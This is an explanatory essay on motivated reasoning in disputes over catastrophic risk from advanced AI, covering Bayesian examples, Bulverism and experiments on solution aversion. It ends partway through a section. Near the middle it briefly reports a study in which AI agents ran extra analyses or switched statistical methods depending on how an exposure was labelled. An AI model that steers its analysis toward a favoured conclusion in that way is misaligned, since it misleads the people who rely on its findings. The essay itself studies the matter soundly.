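# Motivated reasoning and emotional resistance to claims about advanced AI risk

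## The claims people resist and what motivated reasoning means

Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence far more powerful than today's could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Others, many of them just as expert, think this risk is negligible or greatly overstated. They are usually called AI risk skeptics, a name that implies nothing about why they hold this view. People who accept the warnings often say that skeptics find the thought too frightening or, if they build AI for a living, too threatening to their work. Skeptics explain the people who warn in much the same way. Both sides are appealing to motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers the evidence for it.

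This sort of explanation is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing answered a series of objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he named "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who consider the matter at all. He seems to have been thinking more about humans losing their rank than their lives. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily so, since then they cannot lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it.

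Turing declined to refute the heads-in-the-sand objection because he thought it too insubstantial. He joked that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. The objection gives a reason to wish that machines had limits but no reason to think they do, unlike the objection from mathematical logic that he takes up next and answers with reasons. He also guessed that people who held the heads-in-the-sand objection would take little interest in any criterion for deciding whether a machine thinks, which makes sense if their belief never rested on evidence.

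Hardly anyone argues so openly from a wish about advanced AI. Objectors give reasons, and we need to know exactly what they object to before asking whether a wish motivates those reasons.

### Three claims

Turing's objector already believes that thinking machines would be terrible. That is why he denies that they are possible. So he accepts one part of the warning and rejects another, and the same can happen with the warnings about advanced AI, which bundle three claims:

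- The capability claim is that people can build AI systems far more powerful than today's, and perhaps soon.
- The danger claim is that such systems could cause catastrophe, through misuse or through loss of human control.
- The policy claim is that the danger justifies a slowdown, a ban or precautionary regulation, meaning rules that governments impose before anyone has shown harm, because the possible harm is so severe.

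The danger claim is about what such systems could do if someone built them, and the policy claim is about what the danger would justify if it were real. Because both claims are conditional, a person can reject any one of the three claims and keep the other two. Of the four short objections below, the first two follow entries in a catalogue by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), and the other two are invented.

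- "Machines like that are centuries away." This rejects the capability claim, or at least the "soon" in it. The speaker can still think that such a machine would be deadly and that governments should ban it if it ever came close.
- "We can always just turn it off." This rejects the danger claim. The speaker may expect superhuman machines within five years, and may agree that a machine with no working off switch would call for strict rules.
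- "It might well kill us, but a licensing law here would only move the work abroad." This rejects the policy claim and nothing else.
- "A program that predicts the next word will never outwit anyone, and licensing it would only protect the biggest companies." This sentence attacks the capability claim and the policy claim together. It leaves open what a machine that *could* outwit people would do.

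The fourth speaker's motives are the hardest to judge, because he could have said the same sentence whether or not his reasoning was motivated. He may have come to his doubts about next-word prediction on technical grounds and his doubts about licensing on economic ones, or he may have disliked licensing first and then found the technical doubt convenient.

A single label such as "denial" hides these differences. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, and he applies the term even to people who accept the risk but do not act on it. The label therefore covers both someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible and someone who thinks it is likely but carries on as before. Calling the doubt "unwarranted" also assumes an answer to the question in dispute. He does allow that doubt about future superintelligent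 systems can reasonably be called skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems for safety.

### Wanting a conclusion and being wrong

Most later work on the subject starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She counted as a motive any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy motives, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional motives, where a person wants a particular answer. The term "motivated reasoning" usually doesn't cover both, because it would then apply to everybody who reasons and be useless. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reserve it for cases in which a directional motive is strong, outweighs the wish to be accurate and biases the conclusion.

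In Kunda's account, a wish influences belief indirectly, by steering the search for reasons. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well academically recalls more of her past successes than her failures, and perhaps works out a theory of why her personality suits study. Everything she comes up with may be true, and she feels objective because she doesn't realize that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion. If she finds too little support, she has to give up the conclusion. People believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", Kunda wrote, and they often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong.

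In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and insistently about AI, draws on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich to describe motivated reasoning. People ask whether the evidence allows them to accept a conclusion they like, but whether it compels them to accept one they dislike.

A motivated skeptic will therefore have arguments, as will a motivated believer, and some of those arguments may be good despite the motive. Having arguments doesn't show that someone's reasoning is unmotivated. Wishes also have the most influence where evidence is thin. Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern neural-network research and now warns about where it leads, points out in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that nobody has experience of machines more intellectually capable than people,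 so nobody has statistics on what is safe. On a question like this, "reason permits" a wide range of conclusions in both directions. Expertise may not help much either. Dan Kahan, who studies how political and cultural loyalties affect the reading of evidence, notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found the effect in expert scientists. He calls this humbling, unless we see it only in those who disagree with us.

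People can make many mistakes about AI without wanting them to be true. Turing gave a cold explanation (one that involves no desire) a few pages after discussing the "heads in the sand" objection. Many people told him that a machine would never be able to do some particular thing, and he attributed this to ordinary induction. A person has seen thousands of machines, each ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines are like that.

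Exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating how fast a doubling quantity grows, works in a similar way. Suppose some ability doubles every four months. After one year it is at eight times its starting level, and after two years at sixty-four times. Someone who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line expects four times after one year and seven after two. That person badly misjudges the capability claim without caring whether it is true. People can also make the opposite error without any motive, by extending a doubling trend long past the point where it flattens.

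The lack of vivid examples is another cold cause. Yudkowsky cites research finding that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the floods they have experienced as an upper limit on the floods they need to worry about. No one has experienced human extinction, so the same habit may lead people to underestimate its probability. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a dialogue with Meindertsma, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov says he has no mental picture of how an AI catastrophe would happen. Ivanov accepts the warnings and has had panic attacks over them, so a wish to disbelieve cannot explain why he lacks this picture.

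Some cases are hard to classify as motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which Finucane and colleagues gave people information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem more beneficial. The people then rated its risks lower, though the information had no logical bearing on risk. A general good feeling about the technology seems to have influenced both judgements. Yudkowsky reports the same thing of himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him no anxiety at all. His feeling distorted his belief, but it isn't clear that he *wanted* AI to be safe in any sense that Kunda's account requires.

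Ignorance and indifference both differ from motivated reasoning. A person who has never met the argument for the danger claim has nothing to resist, and Yampolskiy lists unfamiliarity with the literature among the causes of skepticism. An indifferent person can accept the claim and still not be moved by it. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, three groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The mean was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, though nobody was denying that the birds would die. Similarly, someone who accepts all three claims about AI but feels no more about eight billion deaths than about eight thousand has a problem other than motivated disbelief.

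Of the reactions related to motivated reasoning, only avoidance involves a wish. Joep Meindertsma, Ivanov's partner in the dialogue and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, says many people tell him he is right but that they would rather not go into it because it sounds so bad. This wish affects whether they look at the evidence, and they may never get as far as weighing any.

### The motives on offer

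Nearly all the published lists of motives are guesses by people who accept the warnings. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The AI researcher Andrew Critch was more careful than most in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, which he cut from a 2018 draft. He chose biases that had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments, including optimism bias and the illusion of control, and argued that they would impair developers' judgement of their own systems. But the research he cites on optimism bias is about things like cancer and car accidents, and he extends it to AI himself. He also notes that scope insensitivity, the failing in the bird study, could make people overestimate AI risk as easily as underestimate it. Meindertsma and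 Ivanov say at the outset that they are both "doomers", and that a pair of skeptics discussing doomers would probably find a lot of interesting things.

A proposed motive is useful only if it predicts which claim a person will deny. Most of the motives below also have a counterpart that could lead someone to accept the warnings.

Yudkowsky, Meindertsma, Ivanov and PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* all propose fear of death as a motive. Denying either the capability claim or the danger claim makes the threat go away, so a frightened person can find relief by denying whichever is easier. Meindertsma has noticed that people who dismiss the risk do so for different reasons. Some think dangerous systems are very far off, others that such systems will be safe by default, and others that nobody will build a system that cannot be made safe. He thinks some of this is coping.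 But people would also give different reasons if the case for the danger had several weak steps and different people had spotted different ones. Fear gives people no reason to deny the policy claim, and Meindertsma thinks the prospect of a pause makes the danger easier to take in. Ivanov says that he is an anxious person and that this contributes to his own concern, so fear may draw some people toward the warnings while driving others away. Bengio says in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If that is accurate, his fear gives him a motive to reject the conclusion he has reached, though other motives might still favour it.

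Turing's motive, the wish to remain special, is separate from fear of death and allows a sharper prediction, that people will deny the capability claim in particular, even about a harmless machine. Yampolskiy quotes a modern version from Seth Baum, another researcher on catastrophic risks, who suggests that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of self-worth and that some could reject information about it for that reason alone. The old human taste for stories about the end of the world may be a counterpart to this motive. At the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, James Hughes gave a talk on "millennialist cognitive biases", which he connected with millennial beliefs found across cultures. Someone with these biases should accept the capability claim in its most dramatic form and expect either ruin or salvation, with little in between.

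Money is the motive people cite most readily. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies, and cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to explain something to a man whose salary depends on not understanding it. This motive would lead a developer to deny the danger claim and the policy claim, but not the capability claim, since a company that sells AI gains when investors expect a great deal from it. Someone whose income depends on AI remaining weak does have a motive to deny the capability claim. Ivanov mentions a friend who opened an online school to train junior programmers in 2023, when, in Ivanov's view, companies were about to stop hiring them. Sinclair's remark also applies to a researcher with a grant to prevent catastrophe, who has a financial motive to affirm the danger claim, about as well as it does to a developer with stock options.

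Careers affect what people say as well as what they believe. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. A scientist who worries but keeps quiet looks like a skeptic to others, though he is hiding a belief rather than reasoning badly.

Professional pride overlaps with financial interest, but a person can have one without the other. Bengio writes that it is painful for researchers to face the idea that they may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and that human nature leads people to find comfort in reassuring arguments instead. If so, researchers should tend to deny the danger, especially in their own line of work, and a retired professor with no shares should be as prone to this as a founder. For people who warn about the danger, the corresponding motives are a sense of purpose and a reputation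 for having foreseen it. Ivanov adds enjoyment, since he finds work on AI safety "a lot of fun", though Meindertsma doesn't and wishes he did. It is doubtful that pride and money can be told apart in practice. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. He may resist the claim because he enjoys coffee or because being a coffee drinker is part of who he is, and they leave open whether any motive works without involving self-image. An AI engineer's salary raises the same difficulty, because it may also matter to the engineer's self-image.

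Group loyalty predicts that a person will deny whatever his group denies, and that he will shift when the group does. Hutmacher and colleagues note that party identity in the United States has produced motivated reasoning on subjects as different as gun regulation and climate policy. The same motive pushes someone whose friends and colleagues all accept the warnings about AI to accept them too.

Dislike of the messengers is close to group loyalty, but here a person resists a claim because of who makes it. Such a person would be expected to deny whatever the disliked people say, usually the danger claim, and to find the same claim more believable from someone he trusts. PauseAI lists the forms this takes, which are saying that those who warn are a cult, want attention or power, or are helping AI companies raise funding. These are also the motives that critics most often propose for issuing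 the warnings. PauseAI says that such theories are comforting and that the correct explanation is that AI is dangerous. That assumes what the critics dispute, and any criticism of the people who warn would then count only as a symptom of motivated reasoning. Dislike could also bias people toward the danger claim, since distrust of large technology companies could make a person readier to believe that their products are deadly.

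A person who accepts the danger but opposes a licensing law, because he thinks it would fail or cost too much, has rejected the policy claim and shown no sign of bias. It is more suspicious if his dislike of the law makes him doubt the danger. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, named this disbelief in a problem that comes from disliking its proposed remedy "solution aversion". They tested the idea on environmental science and crime and found signs of it among conservatives and liberals. In Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Troy Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". A similar bias can work in the other direction, when someone who wanted the technology industry under control long before he heard of extinction risk finds the danger claim plausible partly because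 it would justify what he already favours.

Solution aversion and fear of death should lead people to react in opposite ways to the message that AI could kill them and that a government ban would prevent it. People who disbelieved the danger out of fear should find it easier to admit, because the ban offers a way out, while those who disbelieved it because they dislike regulation should doubt it more when the ban is mentioned.

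## How to tell a motive from an honest disagreement

A person can read a new warning about AI, think about it and have good reasons for not changing his mind. People who already accept the warnings may still take this as a sign that he doesn't want to believe them. A small calculation shows why it is so hard for others to tell whether someone has good reasons.

### Three readers and one warning

Three readers each think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. An AI laboratory then warns that the systems it is building could cause one. How much the readers should change their estimates depends on how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

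Reader A starts with a 10% estimate that the danger is real, and thinks a laboratory would issue this warning 90% of the time if it were and 30% of the time if it weren't. Out of a hundred possible worlds, ten are dangerous and ninety are safe. The laboratory issues its warning in nine of the dangerous worlds and 27 of the safe ones. Nine of the 36 worlds with a warning are therefore dangerous, so A raises the estimate to 25%. The calculation is quicker in odds. A starts at odds of 1 to 9, and the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

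Reader B thinks laboratories would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, perhaps because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. The warning then appears in nine dangerous worlds and 81 safe ones, so the chance of danger given the warning is nine in 90, or 10%. B's estimate stays the same because he considered the warning and concluded that it isn't evidence either way.

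Reader C trusts the warning as much as A does, so the evidence takes him to odds of 3 to 9. He finds this unwelcome and shrinks the odds to a third, which brings him back to 1 to 9, or 10%. In practice, C would do this without calculating, by looking for a few more objections than he would have if the news had been good and stopping once he felt comfortable.

If a survey asked B and C for their estimates before and after the warning, both would answer 10% each time. This is observational equivalence, where two explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing it can't show which is correct. Asking for reasons may not help either, because C can say that laboratories always issue such warnings, and he may believe it.

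Lilley and Wheaton (2024), who study motivated reasoning in politics, point out that it is much easier to accuse people of it than to prove it. To say that someone changed their beliefs too little, we need to know how much they should have changed them. It may be rational for people to discard information that is very far from what they already believe, because such information is less plausible to begin with.

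### When the wish came first

Reader C's wish affects his estimate only when bad news arrives. A wish that was already affecting the estimate beforehand is even harder to detect. A fourth reader, D, has hoped for years that AI will turn out to be safe. On his evidence alone he would give odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, but his wish cuts the odds to a third of that, so he says 10% like everyone else. Then the laboratory issues its warning. D trusts it as much as A does, and his evidence now supports odds of 3 to 3, or 50%. His wish again cuts the odds to a third, and he says 25%.

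To an observer, D has done exactly what A did. He looks open to evidence and changes his estimate by the right amount, but at each stage he reports at most half the probability that his evidence supports.

The political scientist Andrew Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, showed that this holds generally, given one natural way of modelling people who want both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion. For anyone with a directional motive, there is a possible person without one who would hold the same beliefs whatever evidence they both saw. Little calls this person a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", and in the example A is D's. So comparing how skeptics and believers respond to the same news can't reveal a motive in either group, even over a long series of news. People also can't show that they have no motive by showing that their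 changes of mind fit Bayes' rule, since D's do too.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, think that hardly any study could detect a motive that affects only a person's initial belief. They also think this kind of motive does less harm in the long run, because people with different initial beliefs converge as information accumulates. Given enough warnings, D would eventually come to agree. This is less comforting for an existential risk, where the most convincing evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

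Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often fail to isolate the effect of a political motive. Researchers often describe identical methods to everyone but vary whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics, or they give everyone identical information but vary which party endorses it. A similar experiment on AI could show everyone the same safety test and tell half of them that the AI system passed and the other half that it failed. If people skeptical of AI risk thought worse of the test when the system failed, the cause could be a motive or their prior beliefs. Changing the result changes both how welcome it is and how well it fits what they already believed, and someone who thinks these systems are harmless has an honest reason to suspect a test that finds otherwise. The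 experiment would identify a motive only if changing the result affected people's judgement through the motive alone.

Little and Nunnari asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans about six state ballot proposals. Participants rated a reason about 10 points higher out of 100 if it supported the view they already held. An endorsement from their own party's politicians, rather than the other party's, raised their stated chance of voting for a proposal by about 12 percentage points. Reading a reason for the proposal, rather than one against it, raised that chance by about 5 points. These results could reflect partisan bias, but Little and Nunnari point out that people who sincerely think they and their party tend to be right about policy would respond in the same way.

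### Tests that could separate B from C

Reader B, who distrusts laboratories, and Reader C, who dislikes the conclusion, should respond differently to good news. Suppose the laboratory had every opportunity to warn but stayed silent. On A's assumptions, the laboratory stays silent in 1 of the 10 dangerous worlds and 63 of the 90 safe ones, so A's estimate of the danger falls from 10% to about 1.6%. B thinks laboratories are as likely to warn in a safe world as in a dangerous one, so he learns nothing from their silence either and stays at 10%. C has no reason to resist good news, so C's estimate falls to about 1.6%, as A's does.

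C's estimate can therefore fall but never rise. An honest reasoner can't be in that position, because if he expected the evidence to lower his estimate on average, he should have lowered it already. So anyone who ignores a laboratory's warnings for B's reason should give its silence no weight either. Someone who treats every warning from a laboratory as a confession and every reassurance as public relations makes the same mistake in the other direction, because his estimate can only rise.

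Real good news and real bad news are rarely equally strong evidence, and equal scrutiny isn't always the right standard anyway. It makes sense to check a living-room thermometer that reads 300 degrees but not one that reads 20. *Of preferences and priors* describes a way to reduce this problem. Some partisans judged the quality of a study before they knew whether its results suited their politics, and their ratings served as a benchmark for those of partisans who did know. What partisans wanted to be true and what they already believed each independently shifted their ratings away from the benchmark. Skeptics and worriers about AI risk could similarly commit to a judgment of whether a safety evaluation is well designed before hearing how the system did. Even so, changing that judgment afterward wouldn't prove bias, because a surprising result can be a good reason to doubt the test, just as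 a reading of 300 is a good reason to doubt the thermometer.

A full record of the reasoning behind a conclusion would help to tell a motive from an honest disagreement, and software can keep such a record, though people don't. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents synthetic health records to analyse, keeping the numbers the same but labelling the exposure as COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol, which they had already thought the most plausible cause. An honest analyst with the same prior beliefs might do that too. But according to the logs, some agents also ran more analyses or chose different statistical methods depending on the label. Yang calls this motivated reasoning in the sense of protecting a prior belief, which need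 not involve the agents wishing for anything.

Applying a different standard to the same step in an argument is more suspicious than running extra checks on a surprising result, which is not suspicious in itself. Someone might reject extrapolating trends when it predicts dangerous systems within five years, then extrapolate a trend to show that progress is about to stall. Someone on the other side might cite surveys of experts when the answers are alarming, but say that experts are in denial when the answers are not. Double standards like these can still come from carelessness, but outsiders can see them without knowing the right answer.

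Another approach is to ask people in advance. Lilley and Wheaton compared how much people changed their beliefs when they received information as fact and when they received it as a hypothetical, reasoning that people have less need to defend themselves against something that may not be true. Little and Nunnari report that people in the study changed their beliefs less in response to the real information, particularly if it was unfavourable. Before the laboratory says anything, someone could ask B and C what they would believe if it issued a warning. B would say 10%. C would say 25%, and would later have to explain why he was still at 10%. He might have a good explanation, since a real warning comes with details that the hypothetical one lacked, such as who signed it and how vague it was. People also readily promise to change their minds in response to evidence they never expect to see.

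Michael Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) controls for prior beliefs. He first asks each person for a median guess, a number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Then a source that may or may not be truthful tells them the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. Because they consider both messages equally likely to be true, neither gives them a reason to trust or distrust the source. If people trust the message they like more than the one they dislike, their prior beliefs can't explain it. Little and Nunnari report that people tended to trust the message they liked more. A study of AI risk might ask how many serious accidents involving AI systems a government will record next year.

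Few tests are cleaner than this one, but it only works for questions with a numerical answer that someone can look up, and most of the dispute about advanced AI isn't about such questions. A result that shows no bias would not prove much either. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models a motivated person as someone who acts as if he had received an extra piece of evidence for what he wants to believe, which is almost exactly what C does. In that model, the same person reasons honestly on any question that doesn't engage his motives, so he could be fair about next year's accident count and still not be fair about human extinction.

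#### Changing the remedy

If C dislikes the danger claim because of the regulation that comes with it, he should find the claim easier to accept when someone attaches a milder remedy to the same evidence. Campbell and Kay tested this effect, called solution aversion, in the same way on other topics. B's distrust of laboratories has nothing to do with the remedy, so changing the remedy should not change his estimate.

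The weakness is that a remedy can itself be evidence. If experts who could have asked for voluntary testing ask for a ban instead, they presumably think the problem is grave, and an honest reader might become more worried. This would hide some of C's aversion. A remedy can also make an honest reader less worried. Suppose A suspects that some people wanted to regulate the technology industry anyway, and so expects to hear the warning 45% of the time in a safe world, rather than 30%. The warning is now only twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and A ends up at 18% rather than 25%. He looks averse to the remedy, but he only trusts the messenger less. A researcher could tell participants that the remedy was drawn by lot, so that they wouldn't take it as evidence of what any expert thinks. But the test would then be rather unlike a public debate, where the people who describe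 the problem usually choose the remedy too.

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a test can tell a motive from an honest disagreement only if researchers change the desire itself, and that earlier studies have not cleanly done this. Changing someone's interests comes closest.

#### Changing the person's interests

People sometimes worry less about AI risk after joining an AI company, or more after leaving one. Self-interest could explain the change, but so could an honest change of mind. Someone may take a job because they have already stopped worrying, or leave because they have started. They also get new colleagues and see things that outsiders don't, and either can change an honest person's views. The change would be stronger evidence of a motive if it came after the job offer but before the person had learned anything new, although outsiders can rarely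 establish the dates.

In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned 1,500 participants to argue for or against ballot proposals, with a bonus for being more persuasive than another participant. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others only afterwards. The order should not change an honest reasoner's conclusion, because he ends up with the same evidence. Among people who learned their side afterwards, those who argued for a proposal ended up about 7 points more willing to vote for it than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. Knowing their side early seems to have affected how they took in what they read. In the earlier experiment with party endorsements, the order made no detectable difference, and the data ruled out an effect of more than about one point.

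Little and Nunnari suspect from this that politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing, are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If they are right, people who debate AI professionally, on either side, may be more prone to it too. But applying the finding to them is a large extrapolation from an online task about ballot proposals with no strong party associations. The order test also misses some motives. It detects people who filter information as it comes in, but it would miss C, who accepts all the evidence and then shrinks his final odds to a third, because he would reach 10% whatever order he heard it in.

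#### Payment and privacy

Kunda thought that a wish to be accurate leads people to use the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate. If so, paying for accuracy should weaken C's distortion and not affect B. Little and Nunnari paid participants for accurate answers about how many other people would support a proposal. Arguing a side affected those answers about half as much as it affected people's own voting intentions. The two questions differ in more than payment, so payment may not be the reason. Payment can also make an honest but lazy person think harder, and it can stop people from showing loyalty by giving answers they don't believe. So if payment changes an answer, that shows the unpaid answer wasn't the person's best, but it doesn't show why.

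Bets on AI catastrophe are also hard to arrange because nobody can collect after human extinction. A skeptic can instead pay a worrier now, and the worrier repays more later if no catastrophe has happened. But the terms then depend partly on how much each of them wants money now and whether the skeptic expects to be repaid. Bets on nearer events, such as whether an AI system will pass some test by 2028, are easier to settle, but they mostly concern what AI will be able to do rather than whether it will be dangerous.

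Comparing private with public statements is useful for detecting a lack of candour, but it doesn't show whether a motive has shaped someone's reasoning. C believes his 10%, so he would write the same number in his diary. The comparison would catch someone who has privately moved to 25% but says 10% in public because of his employer or his friends. Private statements have audiences too. An executive who tells colleagues he is terrified may want them to work harder.

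Asking people whether they are biased may also help. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, by Cusimano and Lombrozo, reports that people have few illusions about their own bias when it comes to moral beliefs. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to give up hope for humanity, or wrong to be complacent about its future, may admit that this influences their judgment of AI risk. There is less reason to expect the same frankness from someone whose motive is money.

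#### Whether B is honest

B has so far been the example of an honest reader, but his distrust of laboratories may itself come from a wish. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models how a motive about one question affects beliefs about related ones, so that people with different political motives, for example, reach different conclusions about whether the media are biased. Similarly, B might have started to distrust laboratories when they first said something he didn't want to hear.

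Suppose he can't decide between A's view of laboratories and his own, and gives each a weight of one half. He would then put the chance of a warning in a safe world at 60%, halfway between A's 30% and his own 90%. That makes the warning one and a half times as likely if the danger is real, so he should raise his estimate of the danger to about 14%. But *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) considers people who instead pick one explanation and reason from it alone. Such a person would end up at 25% using A's view or 10% using his own. If he is undecided, even a slight preference for good news can decide which view he picks, and his reasoning from there will be correct. We can then check only whether he distrusted laboratories before it was convenient, and whether he distrusts them on other subjects too.

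### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

Even if the tests showed beyond doubt that a skeptic's reasoning was motivated, he might still be right. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a poor source for a chemical theory, but chemists accept the ring because of their experiments.

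C. S. Lewis described a more aggressive form of the mistake in his essay *Bulverism* (1941). He named it after an imaginary thinker, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he didn't need to refute anyone. He could assume that the other person was wrong and explain how they had become so silly. Lewis insisted on showing *that* someone is wrong before explaining why. If a man claims to have a large bank balance, examining his psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check the accounts. If the sums are wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why he got them wrong.

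Both sides of the AI dispute sometimes explain an opponent's belief by his motives before anyone has answered his reasons, which is Bulverism. For example, one side says a researcher denies the danger because he can't face what he has built, and the other says a campaigner believes in it because it makes his life feel important.

People who defend talking about motives usually reply that motives matter when judging testimony, though not when judging arguments. "We can always turn it off" is an argument, which anyone can examine and whose merit doesn't depend on who makes it. "I have worked on these systems for thirty years and I am not worried" is testimony, so the listener has to decide how far to trust the speaker. To decide, the listener needs to know how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were false, and a motive affects that likelihood. B reasons about laboratories in this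 way, and the reasoning is not fallacious.

A motive can also make testimony stronger evidence when the testimony goes against it. Suppose an engineer would lose her job for warning about her employer's system. She would speak up only half the time if the danger were real, but perhaps 5% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 53%. A warning from someone with nothing to lose would usually be weaker evidence.

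A motive can justify only a limited discount, however. At most, B can treat the laboratory's warning as worthless, which leaves him at 10%, where he started, rather than at 2%. To go below 10%, he would need a reason to think that laboratories warn *more* often when there is no danger. People easily overshoot like this. They hear that an industry has paid for a reassuring study and become more worried than if there had been no study.

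Arguments often depend partly on testimony. A speaker's motives can't change whether his conclusion follows from his premises, but listeners also need to know whether the premises are true. In arguments about advanced AI, they often have to take some premises on trust, such as the results of a company's internal tests or an expert's feel for what the next systems will do. A motivated speaker may also make arguments that are each sound but leave out what doesn't suit his side. In Little and Nunnari's second experiment, people were much more likely to use information in their arguments if it suited the side they had to defend. It is more sensible to look for what such a speaker left out than to dismiss him, though it takes more work.

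Lewis's bank balance is an easy case because someone can check the claim by doing the arithmetic. Nobody can yet check claims about machines that don't exist in the same way. Motives are therefore more relevant, since more of the case rests on people's judgement. Bulverism, which explains why people are wrong without first showing that they are, is also more tempting, since there is no agreed answer that could prove the accuser wrong. But the accuser's own estimate rests on judgement too, so if he asks others to discount their estimates for motive, he should also discount his own.

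### Stories that work in both directions

The philosopher Karl Popper complained in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that some psychological theories could explain anything. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

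People can find a motive to explain almost any view about AI. An executive who says his product is safe can be accused of protecting his revenue, and one who says it might kill everyone can be accused of advertising its power. A researcher who resigns in protest is said to want attention, while one who stays and keeps quiet is said to want his salary. A motive that can be adapted this easily to opposite behavior explains nothing. An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. If a financial motive makes an executive equally likely to reassure us or warn us, each has at most about a 50% chance, so whatever he says is weak evidence that money made him say it.

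Formal theories have the same weakness if someone chooses them after the fact. In Augias and Barreto (2022), *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, a person picks his beliefs by weighing the pleasure of expecting a good outcome against the psychological strain of departing from the evidence, and ends up too optimistic. In a footnote, Augias and Barreto point to a model with very similar mathematics in which a person guards against the worst case because his evidence may be misleading, and ends up too cautious. A theorist who chose between these models after learning what somebody believed could explain optimists and pessimists equally well. Augias and Barreto avoid this because their model uses a person's stakes to predict the direction of his bias in advance. Someone who skips a costly preventive treatment does best if the illness is mild, so they predict that wishful people will resist information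 campaigns that promote the treatment. If precautionary regulation of AI is like the treatment, costly now and useless if the danger isn't real, wishful people should be hard to persuade of the danger. People who would pay none of the cost should be easier to persuade, which researchers can test.

Accusers can also attribute a skeptic's poor arguments to denial and his good ones to a talent for rationalizing. The idea that ability helps people rationalize can at least be tested. *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's political beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold after seeing the same evidence. More analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that their ability made political bias worse. It would be rash to assume the same of AI researchers reasoning about AI, but nobody is entitled to assume the opposite and treat a good argument as evidence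 of motivated reasoning.

A motive can be the real explanation for someone's view even if it could also explain the opposite view. Money could push one executive to play down the danger and another to play it up. But anyone who offers such an explanation has to say beforehand what would count against it. For example, if retired AI researchers denied the danger just as often as employed ones, that would count against the claim that researchers deny it to protect their salaries.

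## Experiments on disbelief when the remedy or the fact is unwelcome

Researchers have tested solution aversion by attaching different remedies to the same evidence about climate change, crime and COVID-19. Nobody appears to have tested it with AI.

### Campbell and Kay's four studies

Republicans in the United States doubt climate science more than Democrats do, and Campbell and Kay suspected that this was because Republicans disliked the usual remedies rather than the thought of warming itself. They ran one correlational study and three experiments, which covered climate change, air pollution that harms the lungs, and violent home break-ins. The smallest experiment had 120 participants, and all had fewer than 200.

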